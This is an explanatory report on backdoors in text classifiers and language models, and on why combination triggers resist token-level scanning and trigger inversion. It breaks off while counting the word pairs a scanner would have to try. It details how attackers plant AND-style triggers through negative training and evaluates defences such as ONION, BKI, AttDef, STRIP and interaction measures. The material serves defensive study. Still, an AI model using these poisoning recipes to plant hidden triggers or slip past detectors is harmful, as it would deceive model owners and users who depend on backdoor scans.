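# Why token-level scanning and trigger inversion struggle against combination triggers in text models

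## What is a combination trigger, and how does a model learn to need every word of it?

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that someone has trained into a machine learning model and that appears only when the input contains a secret trigger. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) describes it as an implanted rule that makes the model produce the attacker's chosen output when the trigger is present and leaves its behaviour unchanged otherwise. The trigger can be a word, a set of words, a sentence or some other pattern.

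This report covers text classifiers, which assign a passage to one of a few classes (such as toxic or harmless), and language models, which continue a text or answer a prompt. Both read their input as tokens, which are words and fragments of words from a fixed list called the vocabulary. A large language model's vocabulary often has more than 32,000 entries.

Few users train such models from scratch. Most download one, often from a stranger, and fine-tune it, which means they continue its training on a smaller set of examples from their own task. An attacker can therefore publish a model that already contains the backdoor, or put poisoned pages on the web and wait for somebody to train on them. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) consider both routes in *The Trigger in the Haystack*.

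In a small worked example, *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) fine-tunes an open language model to answer simple questions, such as what the capital of Peru is, correctly even when the user suggests a wrong city. A fraction of the training examples start with the phrase "Quartz ledger:" and have their expected answers changed to agree with the user. The finished model answers Lima, but a user who knows the phrase can get it to confirm Quito.

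The usual measure of such an attack is its attack success rate (ASR), the share of inputs containing the trigger that produce the attacker's chosen output. When the model is a classifier, that output is one of its labels, called the target class. In the Quartz ledger example, a working backdoor has an ASR near 1.00, while accuracy on ordinary questions stays at about 0.88. The attacker wants to preserve that accuracy because an owner would notice a drop.

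Defenders either scan models or filter inputs. In model scanning, the defender has the model and a few clean examples, say twenty for each class, and must decide whether the model has a backdoor without ever seeing a triggered input. Bullwinkel and colleagues assume the defender has even less, only the model's files and no prompts known to set off the backdoor. In input filtering, the model is already in use and the defender must decide whether a given input contains a trigger. A filter may receive the whole trigger, mixed in with other words, but a scanner has to work out the trigger without seeing it or find other evidence that it exists.

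### Several words that must appear together

*Trojaning Language Models for Fun and Profit* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) presents TrojanLM, an attack whose triggers are logical combinations of ordinary words. In the paper's opening example, the trigger is the pair "frozen" and "forest", and the model is GPT-2, a text generator from 2019. The user's prompt is about eye damage after a solar eclipse. The attacker adds a sentence about frozen light falling over a forest and leaving dark clouds behind. GPT-2's continuation opens with an insult, then discusses in a serious tone how to measure the damage.

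A combination trigger is a set of several words, T, that should activate a backdoor exactly when all of them appear in the input (a logical AND). If T contains "frozen" and "forest", for example, a prompt with only one of those words should get a normal continuation. The trigger is strict if the model actually behaves this way, so that a partial trigger (some of the words but not all) leaves its output unchanged.

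Three other kinds of trigger resemble a combination trigger. A phrase trigger also has several words, but the attacker trained it without examples containing only part of the phrase, so some of the words may be enough to fire it. Independent triggers form an OR, because each one works alone. An exclusive-or (XOR) trigger fires when exactly one of two words appears.

| Words in the input | Strict combination | Phrase trigger | Independent triggers | Xor |
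|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | normal | normal | normal | normal |
| "frozen" only | normal | may fire | fires | fires |
| "forest" only | normal | may fire | fires | fires |
| both | fires | fires | fires | normal |

Papers use similar terms for two different kinds of backdoor. *Lethe* (2025) uses "multi-trigger" for the AND case, in which the model deviates only if all the triggers appear together. *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs* (2025) uses nearly the same term for the OR case, in which any one trigger is enough. It plants "James Bond", "Martin King" and "Paris France" in one model, and each phrase's attack success rate (ASR) stays within two percentage points of its rate when planted alone. A scanner has three chances to find something when three triggers work independently, but only one, much smaller chance when the trigger is a combination of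 three words.

Zhang and colleagues place the trigger words, such as "frozen" and "forest", inside a generated sentence. They fine-tuned a second copy of GPT-2 on two million pairs of neighbouring sentences, so that it could write a sentence that contains given words and fits a given context. Human raters gave the generated sentences 3.84 out of 5 for fluency, against 3.77 for natural ones. The generator writes a new sentence for each input, and only the trigger words stay the same. A defender who recovered one whole sentence would have a working trigger, but most of its words would be unnecessary.

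In *Rethinking Stealthiness of Backdoor Attack against NLP Models*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2021) tested an attack called SOS on a classifier of film reviews, using the trigger words "friends", "cinema" and "weekend". The order of the words and the text around them made little difference: across four sentences that contained the three words in different orders, the ASR stayed between 95.66% and 95.80%. Order does matter in *BadEngram* (2026), an attack on a memory component inside language models. Its trigger is a run of six tokens, and the ASR falls from 96.60% to 0.08% when the tokens are shuffled.

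### Why attackers combine ordinary words

A single trigger word is hard to choose. If the word is common, innocent users will type it and set off the backdoor by accident, which annoys them and exposes the attack. *The Model Plants the Trigger* (2026), whose attack relies on a word in the model's own earlier answer, lists word frequencies in three collections of chats. "You" has a frequency between 0.53 and 0.83, which makes it useless as a trigger. The paper instead uses "dormant", which is rare in ordinary conversation but can describe both volcanoes and bank accounts. It rules out "petrichor" because bringing that word into a conversation would take suspicious phrasing.

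Rare trigger words seldom set off the backdoor by accident, but they are easier to detect. Many early attacks on text models used strings such as "cf", "mn" and "bb", which hardly occur in normal writing. Yang and colleagues tested how visible these words are using perplexity, a measure that is high when a language model gives a text low probability. They deleted each word of an input in turn and flagged the 10% of words whose removal lowered perplexity most. This caught the rare trigger word 99.96% of the time on IMDB film reviews, but only about 70% of the time on two sets of toxic comments, because those comments already contain rare insults. On IMDB, the detection rate for the three trigger words of SOS, which appear inside a natural sentence, was 1.00%.

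Combining common words avoids both problems. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "frozen" and "forest" each occur in one comment out of a thousand. If they were independent, they would occur together in one comment out of a million. But real words are not independent, and people who write about winter walks will use both. That is probably why so many of the published pairs are words that rarely go together. Zhang and colleagues' list also has "clear" with "potato" and "shut" with "wheel". "Friends", "cinema" and "weekend" is a riskier choice, since an ordinary film review could easily contain all three.

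Using a combination can also make a trigger harder to scan for. In *Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning*, Li, Song and colleagues (2021) point out that a defender can find a single trigger token by trying every entry in the vocabulary. They argue that the computation needed for such a search grows exponentially when the trigger is a combination. Their own triggers are pairs of rare tokens, such as "cf" with "bb", so they are harder to search for but don't blend into the text as ordinary words would.

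### Negative training

A model trained on sentences containing both "frozen" and "forest" usually doesn't learn to require both words. Zhang and colleagues tried this kind of training on toxic-comment classifiers built on two language models, BERT and XLNet. They tested the classifiers on inputs with only one of the two trigger words, which should still get their correct label. With noun-and-verb pairs, accuracy on these inputs was 0.57 for BERT and 0.20 for XLNet, so one word alone made the XLNet classifier give the wrong label about four times in five.

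A toy calculation shows why this happens. Suppose the model adds up a score for the target class, starting from a baseline *b*, with "frozen" adding *a*₁ and "forest" adding *a*₂, and that it chooses the target class when the total is above zero. Ordinary poisoned training imposes two conditions:

- clean inputs stay clean: *b* < 0
- inputs with both words go to the target class: *b* + *a*₁ + *a*₂ > 0

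If *b* = −1, word scores of 0.6 each satisfy both conditions, and the backdoor needs both words. Scores of 3 each also satisfy them, but then either word alone is enough. The training data gives no reason to choose 0.6 over 3. If anything, training favors the larger scores, because it rewards confident answers and larger scores give more confidence. A real language model is far more complicated than a sum, but its training examples have the same gap, because none of them shows what to do when only part of the trigger is present.

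In negative training, the attacker teaches the model to need the whole trigger by adding training inputs that contain only part of it and keep their correct label. In the toy model, this requires *b* + *a*₁ < 0 and *b* + *a*₂ < 0, which rules out word scores of 3. For each sentence with both trigger words, Zhang and colleagues generated one sentence with only the first word and one with only the second. Accuracy on one-word inputs then rose to 0.94 for BERT and 0.98 for XLNet.

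The same happened when GPT-2 completed text. Prompts with only one word of a noun-and-verb pair drew toxic continuations 55.2% of the time without negative training and 8.9% with it. These figures, like those for the classifiers, come from tests where the user retrained only the small component on top of the poisoned model. When the user retrained everything, negative training reduced the toxic share from 21.5% to 1.2%.

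Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Composite Backdoor Attacks Against Large Language Models*, write the whole training objective as a sum of three losses. With *f* for the model, *x* for an input, *y* for its correct output, *y*\* for the attacker's output, *T* for the full trigger and *S* for a part of it, it comes to this:

average of ℓ(*f*(*x*), *y*) + average of ℓ(*f*(*x* with *T*), *y*\*) + average of ℓ(*f*(*x* with *S*), *y*)

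Here ℓ is the penalty for a wrong output. The first term keeps the model useful and the second plants the backdoor. The third, negative training, is the only term that separates a strict combination from a phrase trigger.

Yang and colleagues add that the inputs with partial triggers must come from every class. If "frozen" appeared only in harmless comments during negative training, the model could learn that "frozen" means harmless, and the attacker would have accidentally planted a second backdoor triggered by that single word.

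Zhang and colleagues also tried the xor trigger, which fires when either word appears alone but not when both appear. The toy model cannot represent this trigger. For each word to fire alone, xor requires *b* + *a*₁ > 0 and *b* + *a*₂ > 0. Adding these gives 2*b* + *a*₁ + *a*₂ > 0, and because *b* is negative, *b* + *a*₁ + *a*₂ > 0 as well. The two words together would then also fire, which xor forbids. A model that learns xor must therefore account for how the two words interact, not just add up their separate effects.

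For xor the training roles swap. The poisoned examples have one word each, and the inputs that should stay clean have both words or neither. These are the results for the BERT classifier of toxic comments, after the user had retrained all of it:

| Attack | Word pair | ASR without negative training | ASR with it | Accuracy on inputs that should stay clean, without | Accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
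| Benign to toxic | noun, verb | 0.875 | 0.860 | 0.100 | 0.990 |
| Benign to toxic | noun, adjective | 0.713 | 0.867 | 0.173 | 0.983 |
| Toxic to benign | noun, verb | 0.890 | 0.940 | 0.010 | 0.440 |
| Toxic to benign | noun, adjective | 0.880 | 0.940 | 0.010 | 0.457 |

In the noun-and-verb row at the top, accuracy on the inputs that should stay clean rises from 0.100 to 0.990, and the attack remains almost as effective. In the other direction, where the attacker wants toxic comments to pass as benign, more than half of the inputs that should stay clean still get the wrong label. Xor did worse again in question answering, where the ASR reached only 0.411 for the noun-and-verb pair even with negative training. Models can evidently learn the xor interaction, though not reliably. The AND relationship, which is what matters for scanning, is easier to learn.

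It costs the attacker little, too. On BERT, in the benign-to-toxic attack, single nouns had an ASR of 0.993 and noun-and-verb pairs 0.948.

### The same idea in other attacks

Later attacks kept negative training but changed other details, including which partial triggers the model sees. Huang and colleagues count 2ⁿ − 2 partial versions of an *n*-word trigger, which is every subset except the empty one and the full one. That number is manageable for two words (two subsets) but not for ten (1,022). Yang and colleagues train only on the *n* subsets that lack exactly one word, assuming that a model that ignores two words out of three will also ignore one.

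The negative training seems to generalize to partial triggers it did not cover. On IMDB, the model with the three-word backdoor put between 6.31% and 10.60% of reviews in the target class when just one of the words was added, a kind of input missing from the negative training. With two of the words, the range was 8.10% to 9.29%. A clean model already misclassifies about 6% of such reviews as the target class, so the excess is at most a few percentage points. The construction also worked with four words.

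SOS is also unusual in that Yang and colleagues first train a clean classifier and then change only the embeddings of the trigger words, the lists of numbers through which those words enter the network. They found that the model's attention (roughly, how much weight each word gets in forming the output) concentrated on "friends" when all three words were present. When one of the three was missing, the attention pattern returned to that of a clean model.

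Li and colleagues add a loss term that makes each single piece of the trigger useless on its own. In their illustration, the model labels a sentence from a film review "positive" with 98% confidence. Inserting "cf" leaves the label and confidence unchanged, but inserting both "cf" and "bb" changes the label to "negative" with 99% confidence. They also plant the backdoor in the early layers of the network, which later fine-tuning changes least. The backdoor still only partly survives fine-tuning. On the SST-2 set of film reviews, the pair flipped 54.5% of labels, against 8.9% for a clean model. A single-token trigger planted the same way flipped only 56.5%, so most of the loss comes from the fine-tuning and little of it from requiring two tokens.

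*Watermarking Pre-trained Language Models with Backdooring* (Gu, Huang and colleagues, 2022) uses a combination trigger to prove ownership of a language model. Like an attacker, the owner wants a trigger that nobody else can find. Before releasing the model, the owner plants the trigger "green idea nose", three common words that rarely appear together. If a company later builds a sentiment classifier on the model without permission, the owner can query it with texts containing all three words, and the classifier will label every such text positive. During training, random parts of the combination appear in texts that keep their correct labels, an idea taken from SOS.

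Attackers have more room to spread trigger words out in prompts for large language models, which often contain an instruction ("Detect the sentiment of the sentence") and an input (the sentence itself). Huang and colleagues put one ordinary word in each. In an emotion-labelling task, they used "instantly" in the instruction and "frankly" in the input, with "joy" as the target class. They poisoned 3% of the training data of LLaMA-7B, an open model from Meta, and the attack success rate (ASR) reached 100%. Partial or misplaced triggers wrongly produced "joy" in at most 2.06% of cases, compared with 2.17% to 2.97% in the same test on a model without the backdoor, so partial triggers had no detectable effect by this measure.

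Huang and colleagues at first used only negative examples that contained a single trigger word. The backdoor then activated even when both words were in the same part of the prompt, an arrangement that had never occurred in training. The model had learned that it needed both words, but not where they had to be, so the researchers had to add negative examples with the words in the wrong places. *You Are the Trigger* notes in its survey of earlier work that other attacks spread the pieces of the trigger over successive turns of a conversation.

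The experiments also show that how strictly a model requires the full trigger depends on the amount of training data. With 1% of the data poisoned, the full trigger worked on LLaMA-30B in 50.77% of cases and the input word alone worked in 39.38%, so the model had barely learned the combination. On GPT-J-6B, another open model, the instruction word alone worked 32.94% of the time at 1% poisoning and 3.44% at 3%. Halving the negative examples at 3% raised that rate to 35.11%. An attacker who uses too little poisoned data or too few negative examples ends up with a phrase trigger instead of a combination trigger.

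Requiring every trigger word also makes a backdoor fragile in use, since losing any one word stops it from firing. Sagar, Bhatt and Bidaralli (2022), in *Defending Against Stealthy Backdoor Attacks*, replaced about 30% of the content words in triggered inputs with synonyms and cut the attack success rate of SOS from 99.18% to 22.68%. This helps a defender who handles live inputs, but not one who has only the model and no triggered text to alter.

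### What a partial trigger gives away

Part of a phrase trigger is often enough to activate the backdoor. Before building SOS, Yang and colleagues studied an older attack that uses a fixed sentence about watching a film with friends at a nearby cinema last weekend. The full sentence had an ASR of 95.97%. The part about watching the film with friends had an ASR of 94.41% by itself, and the part about last weekend had 92.65%. The part about the cinema had only 39.59%, but this is still far above the roughly 6% for a clean model. A scanner that found any of these fragments would have strong evidence of a backdoor.

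Bullwinkel and colleagues found the same tendency in current language models. Their trigger was the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars, which takes five tokens, and they trained their models on both triggered and clean examples. They tested 100 random subsets of the five tokens at each size and measured how often each subset set off the backdoor. In gemma-3-270m, a very small model from Google, a single token did so about half the time, and in one version the vertical bar alone was enough. Llama-3.1-8B often responded to three or more tokens. Phi-4-mini was less susceptible, and the researchers saw no clear pattern by model size or fine-tuning method. They conclude that a practical scanner doesn't need to recover the exact trigger, because a partial reconstruction is often enough to expose the model.

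A partial trigger may give little signal until several of its tokens are present. *BadEngram* reports the attack success rate (ASR) as the tokens of its six-token trigger are added in order, starting with the first. The ASR is 0.08% with one token, 1.03% with two, 6.08% with three, 11.68% with four and 79.75% with five. A search that had already found three or four tokens would have a signal to follow, but the first token alone does no better than the shuffled trigger.

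In a strict combination, the signal stays flat until the last word is in place. Published examples come close to that limit but don't always reach it. In Zhang and colleagues' text-completion test, 8.9% of continuations were toxic after one trigger word, compared with 4.2% after clean prompts. Someone who already knew the word could confirm this weak signal, but it is a poor guide for choosing among tens of thousands of candidates.

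If the attacker skips negative training, the XLNet classifier mislabels about 80% of inputs that contain one of the two trigger words without the other, so a defender who happens to try that word has almost found the trigger. Negative training cuts the rate to about 2%, which leads the defender to wrongly rule the word out.

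## Why does scoring one word at a time miss a combination?

Defenders score words one at a time in two procedures. In model scanning, they insert single words into clean texts and count how many labels change. In input filtering, they start from a text that may already contain a trigger and measure how much each of its words matters, either by deleting words and watching the output or by using attribution, which scores each word's contribution to the output. Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2023) make a similar distinction between model inspection and sample inspection in their survey, *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures in Natural Language Processing Models*. A strict combination escapes single-word scanning almost by definition, but filtering often has a better chance of catching it.

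### Inserting single words into clean text

Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020) describe the basic scan in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*. They inserted each word in the vocabulary into a sample of texts and measured its label flip rate, the share of texts from outside the target class that the model then assigned to that class. Then they plotted that rate against the word's frequency in a large collection of books. For film reviews and offensive posts, the five planted triggers ("cf", "mn", "bb", "tq" and "mb") had much higher flip rates than the other rare words. The plot was less clear for spam emails, where the attack itself flipped only about 60% of labels.

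The scan is practical, since 32,000 vocabulary entries and 20 clean texts take 640,000 classifications, but it assumes that a trigger word works alone. For the strict pair "frozen" and "forest", inserting either word doesn't make the model choose the target class unless the clean text already contains the other. If "forest" occurs in one comment out of a thousand, a sample of 20 comments includes it about 2% of the time. Even then, inserting "frozen" flips only one text in 20 to the target class, which is about the error rate of an ordinary classifier.

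Li and colleagues tested the scan against their own attack, scoring every word in the SST-2 film reviews. Single-token triggers had far higher flip rates than the other words. When the trigger was a pair, each piece alone had a flip rate like any other word's, and only the two together flipped labels.

The individual words in real combination triggers still have a small effect on their own, as in the SOS attack of Yang and colleagues. In a scan with 20 texts, the strongest of that attack's three trigger words would flip about two labels, compared with about one in a clean model. The scanner would have to detect that difference among tens of thousands of candidate words. Kurita and colleagues expected this problem, writing that their scan is only as effective as the triggers allow and that triggers of several words would need more sophisticated defences.

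### Deleting words from a triggered text

Now suppose the defender has a comment that contains both "frozen" and "forest", and the model has put it in the target class. Deleting either word restores the correct label, and deleting any other word changes nothing. The test that failed on clean text finds both trigger words here, with one run of the model per word.

Shapley values, a common form of attribution from game theory, give the same result. To compute them, we add the words to an empty text one at a time and record how much each addition changes the output. A word's Shapley value is its average change over all possible orders. In half of the orders, "frozen" comes before "forest", so adding "frozen" changes nothing and adding "forest" changes the output from 0 to 1. In the other half, "forest" comes first and adding "frozen" makes that change. Each trigger word therefore gets a score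 of 1/2, and all the other words get 0.

A filter that removes the highest-scoring word disables this backdoor without having to find the second word, because a strict combination stops working when any part of it is missing. But triggered texts are hard to get. Someone deciding whether to download a model has none, and an operator may not see one until the attack is under way.

Deletion does fail on multi-word triggers that still fire when a word is missing. Suppose an eight-word trigger sentence fires when any five of its words are present. Deleting one word leaves seven, so the output stays the same and every word gets a deletion score of zero. A filter would have to remove four of the eight words to stop the backdoor.

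Shapley values are small here, but not zero. When the words are added in random order, the output changes when the fifth trigger word is added. Each of the eight trigger words is equally likely to be fifth, so each gets 1/8. In a real classifier, ordinary words have scores too, and a strong word such as "awful" could easily score higher than 1/8.

| | One-word trigger | Strict pair | Any five of eight |
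|---|---|---|---|
| Insert one trigger word into clean text | fires | no change | no change |
| Delete one trigger word from triggered text | stops | stops | no change |
| Shapley value of each trigger word | 1 | 1/2 | 1/8 |
| Words a filter must remove | 1 | 1 | 4 |

Yang and colleagues saw this redundancy in the older attack that uses a fixed sentence about a trip to the cinema. Removing one word left the attack working, so they counted a filter as successful only if it flagged more than half of the sentence. For SOS, they required only one flagged word. The negative training that makes a combination hard to scan for thus also makes it easier to disable once someone has a triggered text.

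### Words that look out of place

The best-known filter, ONION, scores words with GPT-2 rather than the suspect model. It removes any word whose deletion makes the perplexity fall sharply. Qi, Chen and colleagues introduced this test in *ONION* (2020), and Yang and colleagues later used it on rare words. *Expose Backdoors on the Way* (2022) uses the same measurement to flag whole inputs. Both methods assume that a trigger word is out of place in its sentence. The measurement doesn't include the word's effect on the classifier, so ONION works the same way whether the backdoor needs one word or three.

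Yang and colleagues prove a bound that shows when this works. It holds for a simple language model that looks only at neighbouring pairs of words. If a text of *m* words has perplexity *P*, then after one word is gone the perplexity is at most about

*r*^(1/(*m* − 1)) × *P*^(*m*/(*m* − 1))

Here *r* is the frequency of the deleted word divided by the probability that its two neighbours occur side by side. If someone has inserted "cf" into the middle of a common phrase, *r* is tiny and deleting "cf" must lower the perplexity. If the word fits its sentence, its neighbours rarely occur side by side, so *r* is larger and deleting the word may even raise the perplexity.

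The bound weakens as the text gets longer. With the invented values *r* = 1/10,000 and *P* = 100, perplexity must fall by at least 21% in a text of 20 words. In a text of 229 words, about the length of an IMDB review, the guaranteed fall is only 2%.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Defending against Insertion-based Textual Backdoor Attacks via Attribution*, found that ONION cut the attack success rate (ASR) on such reviews by less than 0.2 percentage points, even for rare trigger words. Yang and colleagues' filter caught nearly every rare trigger word in IMDB reviews, but the two tests used different cut-offs. Yang and colleagues flagged the top 10% of words, about 23 per review, while Li, Wu and colleagues used one fixed threshold, chosen so that accuracy on clean texts fell by no more than two points.

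Even the generous cut-off fails against trigger words that fit their sentence. Across five datasets, Yang and colleagues' filter flagged at least one SOS trigger word in 0.09% to 6.68% of inputs. ONION worked better in Sagar and colleagues' test on toxic comments, where it lowered the attack success rate of SOS from about 99% to 67.76%. But accuracy on clean comments also fell, from 82.44% to 68.91%, so the filter was probably deleting many harmless words.

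Besides synonym replacement, the same experiment included other edits that don't score words. Deleting a random character from 30% of the content words cut the ASR to 34.05%, and letting BERT refill 30% of the words cut it to 34.76%. Clean accuracy stayed above 80% in both cases. Both edits did better than ONION, though neither identifies trigger words. Their results are close to what chance predicts. If the trigger has three words, as in Yang and colleagues' main experiments, and each escapes the edit with probability 0.7, then all three escape with probability 0.7³, or 34.3%.

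Huang and colleagues also tested ONION on their composite attack. It removed the instruction word in 0% of cases and the input word in 12.10%, so it can have stopped the attack on only about an eighth of the prompts. They attribute this to low perplexity changes. But in the emotion-labelling task, with the trigger words at the end of each part, one word raised the perplexity of the instruction by 505 and of the input by 572. Two words in the same part raised it by 1,601 for the instruction and 1,294 for the input. Spreading the words out clearly helps the attacker, but the remaining changes are not small. The position of the words probably matters a good deal too, and in the ONION test they were near the beginning rather than the end.

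Several odd words can also mask one another. *UOR* (2023), an attack that inserts trigger words repeatedly, largely resisted ONION. The paper suggests that perplexity stays high after one odd word is removed because the others remain. UOR repeats triggers rather than requiring a combination, but any test that deletes one word at a time has the same weakness.

### Words that matter too much

Other filters look inside the suspect model for words with an unusual influence on the output. *Mitigating backdoor attacks in LSTM-based Text Classification Systems by Backdoor Keyword Identification* (Chen and Dai, 2020) introduces an early one, Backdoor Keyword Identification (BKI). It is designed for a defender who has the poisoned training data and needs to find the triggered texts, remove them and train a new model.

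BKI works on LSTMs, an older type of network that reads a text word by word and keeps a running list of numbers called the hidden state. It gives each word the sum of two scores:

- the largest change in any number of the hidden state when the network reads the word
- the largest change in the final hidden state when the word is missing from the text

BKI keeps the five highest-scoring words of each training text and pools them by word and label. It then selects a word that has a high average score and appears fairly often under one label. It penalizes very rare words, because their averages are unreliable, and very common words, because they are probably part of ordinary language. It then discards every text that has the selected word among its top five.

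Chen and Dai tested BKI on six whole-sentence triggers in each of four datasets, 24 poisoned models in all. It removed at least 91% of the poisoned texts, and more than 90% of what it removed was poisoned. This looks surprising because no single word stood out in the earlier example of the eight-word sentence. They say it worked because the networks didn't spread the backdoor evenly over the sentence. With the trigger "time flies like an arrow", "flies" and "arrow" got high scores, and the other words scored about as low as normal ones. BKI also measures changes in the hidden state, so it can detect a word even if deleting it doesn't change the label.

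In principle, BKI should also handle a strict combination, since each word in the combination is decisive in the poisoned texts, but Chen and Dai didn't test one. The method doesn't help someone who has downloaded a finished model, because it needs the training data, which the attacker has no reason to publish.

AttDef, the filter that Li, Wu and colleagues propose, can work on single inputs. It first passes the input to ELECTRA, a language model trained to spot replaced words. If ELECTRA flags nothing, AttDef leaves the input unchanged. Otherwise it uses layer-wise relevance propagation, which works backwards through the classifier's layers to divide the output score among the tokens. It masks each token whose share is above a threshold and classifies the text again. This relies on the assumption that trigger words have the largest shares when they flip a label.

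Over four datasets AttDef cut the ASR by 48.34 percentage points on average, against 44.35 for ONION. When it could also collect suspicious words from the poisoned training data, the average cut was 79.97 points, which shows how much a supply of triggered texts is worth. The results for the fixed trigger sentence "I watched this 3D movie" vary widely:

| Dataset | ASR cut by ONION (points) | ASR cut by AttDef (points) |
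|---|---|---|
| SST-2 film reviews | 3.79 | 22.63 |
| OLID offensive tweets | 45.17 | 30.47 |
| AG News articles | 32.12 | 59.48 |
| IMDB film reviews | 0.19 | 87.44 |

AttDef beats ONION on three of four datasets, so attribution can find enough of a sentence trigger to be useful. But AttDef applies attribution only to texts that ELECTRA has flagged, and this first stage is a weak point. On AG News, ELECTRA flagged 61.18% of the texts with the trigger sentence, compared with at least 83.88% of those with inserted words.

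When Li, Wu and colleagues inserted three trigger words into each OLID tweet, AttDef cut the ASR by only 24.37 points on average, compared with 60.73 points when they inserted one. Shapley values would give this result if the words can substitute for one another, since the three words would split the credit and removing one would not stop the attack. The researchers mainly blame unreliable attribution scores for rare tokens, and they point out that AttDef coped well with three trigger words on AG News and five on IMDB. Split credit is therefore probably part of the problem on OLID, but it can't be a problem on every dataset. The trigger words also don't form a strict combination, because removing one word from a strict combination would have been enough to stop the attack.

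The evidence on strict combinations is mixed. Yang and colleagues suggest that a filter could look for extreme concentrations of attention, like the one on "friends" in SOS. Deleting that word would then be enough to disable the trigger. But Huang and colleagues tried a roughly similar filter, IMBERT, which masks or removes the words with the highest attention scores, and their composite attack still succeeded more than 95% of the time on the emotion-labelling task. They suspect that the link between output and input words is harder to see in a model trained to predict the next word than in an ordinary classifier. If that is right, the filter failed because the scores were poor, and a perfect deletion test would have found either word.

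### Mixing a suspect text with clean ones

STRIP, which comes from image classification, mixes the suspect input with clean ones instead of scoring words. It then measures the model's uncertainty by the entropy of its prediction, which is low when the model gives nearly all the probability to one class. A normal input loses its influence in the mixture, while a trigger should keep entropy low by forcing the same confident answer.

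Zhang and colleagues adapted STRIP to text and tested it on their own attack, TrojanLM. They dropped each word of the suspect text with probability one half, cut the rest into three to five pieces and inserted those into a clean reference text. In their example, "The Security Council is charged with maintaining peace and security among countries" becomes "The Security is charged peace and security". If the trigger had been the combination of "Security" and "Council", losing "Council" would have left it incomplete.

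This procedure should favour an attacker who uses a pair, because a one-word trigger survives in half of the mixtures and a pair in only a quarter. The sentence that needs any five of its eight words would survive in 36%. The results for the toxic-comment classifiers are therefore unexpected. The table gives the share of triggered inputs that STRIP caught at a threshold that allowed 5% false alarms. "Random" is a simpler attack that inserts the trigger words at random positions without writing a sentence around them.

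| Model | Trigger | TrojanLM, non-toxic inputs | TrojanLM, toxic inputs | Random, non-toxic inputs | Random, toxic inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | noun | 0.435 | 0.055 | 0.903 | 0.658 |
| BERT | noun, verb | 0.441 | 0.588 | 0.919 | 0.765 |
| BERT | noun, adjective | 0.558 | 0.709 | 0.950 | 0.805 |
| XLNet | noun | 0.520 | 0.588 | 0.665 | 0.523 |
| XLNet | noun, verb | 0.393 | 0.460 | 0.585 | 0.218 |
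| XLNet | noun, adjective | 0.670 | 0.477 | 0.468 | 0.212 |

On BERT, STRIP caught pairs more often than single nouns in every column. On toxic inputs from TrojanLM, the figures were 0.055 for a noun and 0.588 and 0.709 for the pairs. This is evidence that combinations are not always harder to detect.

Zhang and colleagues attribute it to the "more complicated trigger patterns" of the pairs, but don't say how complexity would lower the entropy. The explanation also doesn't fit XLNet, where pairs were harder to catch in seven of eight comparisons, and Zhang and colleagues leave the difference between the two models to future work. The 0.055 figure is odd, since it is barely above the 5% of clean inputs that STRIP flags anyway. Much of the jump on BERT comes from that one very low starting point, and on non-toxic inputs the noun-and-verb pair gained almost nothing (0.441 against 0.435).

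Negative training may partly explain this. STRIP looks for confident predictions of any class, not only the target class. A model trained on many correctly labelled texts with just one trigger word might be confident about mixtures in which only one trigger word survives. STRIP would then raise an alarm even though the backdoor hadn't fired. This is a guess, and a test would have to record which class the model chose for each mixture.

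Huang and colleagues ran STRIP on a version of their attack for models that answer questions about images. The trigger is a red patch in the image together with the word "perhaps" in the question. They overlaid each suspect image with 100 clean ones, left the question unchanged, and checked how often the answer stayed the same. At a 10% false alarm rate, STRIP caught fewer than 30% of the triggered inputs. They suspect that the question largely determines the answer, so clean inputs also keep their answers when the image changes. The test is weak evidence about text filters, because it never altered the trigger word.

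### Measuring the words together

The direct remedy is to measure how words act together. For two words *a* and *b*, the interaction is

*f*(*ab*) − *f*(*a*) − *f*(*b*) + *f*(neither)

The interaction is the effect of both words minus the sum of their separate effects. For the strict pair in a clean text, it is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1. If only "frozen" is a trigger, it is 1 − 1 − 0 + 0 = 0, so the word has an effect but no interaction. Two independent triggers give 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1, and an exclusive-or trigger gives 0 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −2. The formula distinguishes kinds of trigger that can get the same single-word score. It helps a filter most when independent triggers occur together, because deleting either one alone changes nothing.

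For larger triggers, the interaction between two words depends on the surrounding text. Suppose a trigger requires all three of its words. Inserting two of them into a clean text has no effect, so every pair has an interaction of zero. In a triggered text, where the third word stays in place, each pair has an interaction of 1. For the sentence that fires on any five of eight words, pair interactions are zero even in the triggered text, because deleting two words still leaves six. The output first changes when four trigger words are deleted.

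A filter that tests every pair in an input of *n* words needs 1 + *n* + *n*(*n* − 1)/2 runs of the model: one for the full text, *n* with one word missing, and the rest with two missing. A 40-word comment takes 821 runs, which is slow but possible, and a 230-word review takes 26,566. Finding the redundant sentence by deleting every group of four words would take more than 91,000 runs on the 40-word comment, and trying every subset of the comment's words would take about a trillion.

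Two methods published in 2025, SPEX and ProxySPEX, reduce the computation needed to find interactions in language models by assuming that only a few are large. Both run the model on copies of the input with random sets of words masked. SPEX then recovers the large interactions with a sparse Fourier transform, a technique for finding the few strong components of a signal from few measurements. It can handle inputs of about 1,000 words or other features, compared with about 20 for earlier interaction methods. ProxySPEX fits decision trees to the results of the masked runs and extracts the interactions from the trees, which requires about a tenth as many model runs as SPEX. Both methods were designed to explain ordinary predictions, and using them as backdoor filters would be a new application.

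Random masking works well on the redundant sentence. If each word stays with probability one half, a given trigger word decides the outcome whenever exactly four of the other seven remain, which happens 27% of the time. Deleting only that word from the full text had no effect. With a strict combination of ten words, deleting any one of them from the full text reveals its effect, but under random masking a word matters only when the other nine all remain, which happens in one of every 512 masks on average. A careful filter would therefore use both single-word deletion and random masking.

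These methods all start from a triggered text, which limits the search to the *n* words in it. Someone scanning a model with the same formula has to choose the pairs from the whole vocabulary.

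## How many combinations would a scanner have to try?

BERT's vocabulary has 30,522 entries. A scanner that tries one word at a time has 30,522 candidates, and a scanner that tries every pair has

30,522 × 30,521 / 2 = 465,780,981

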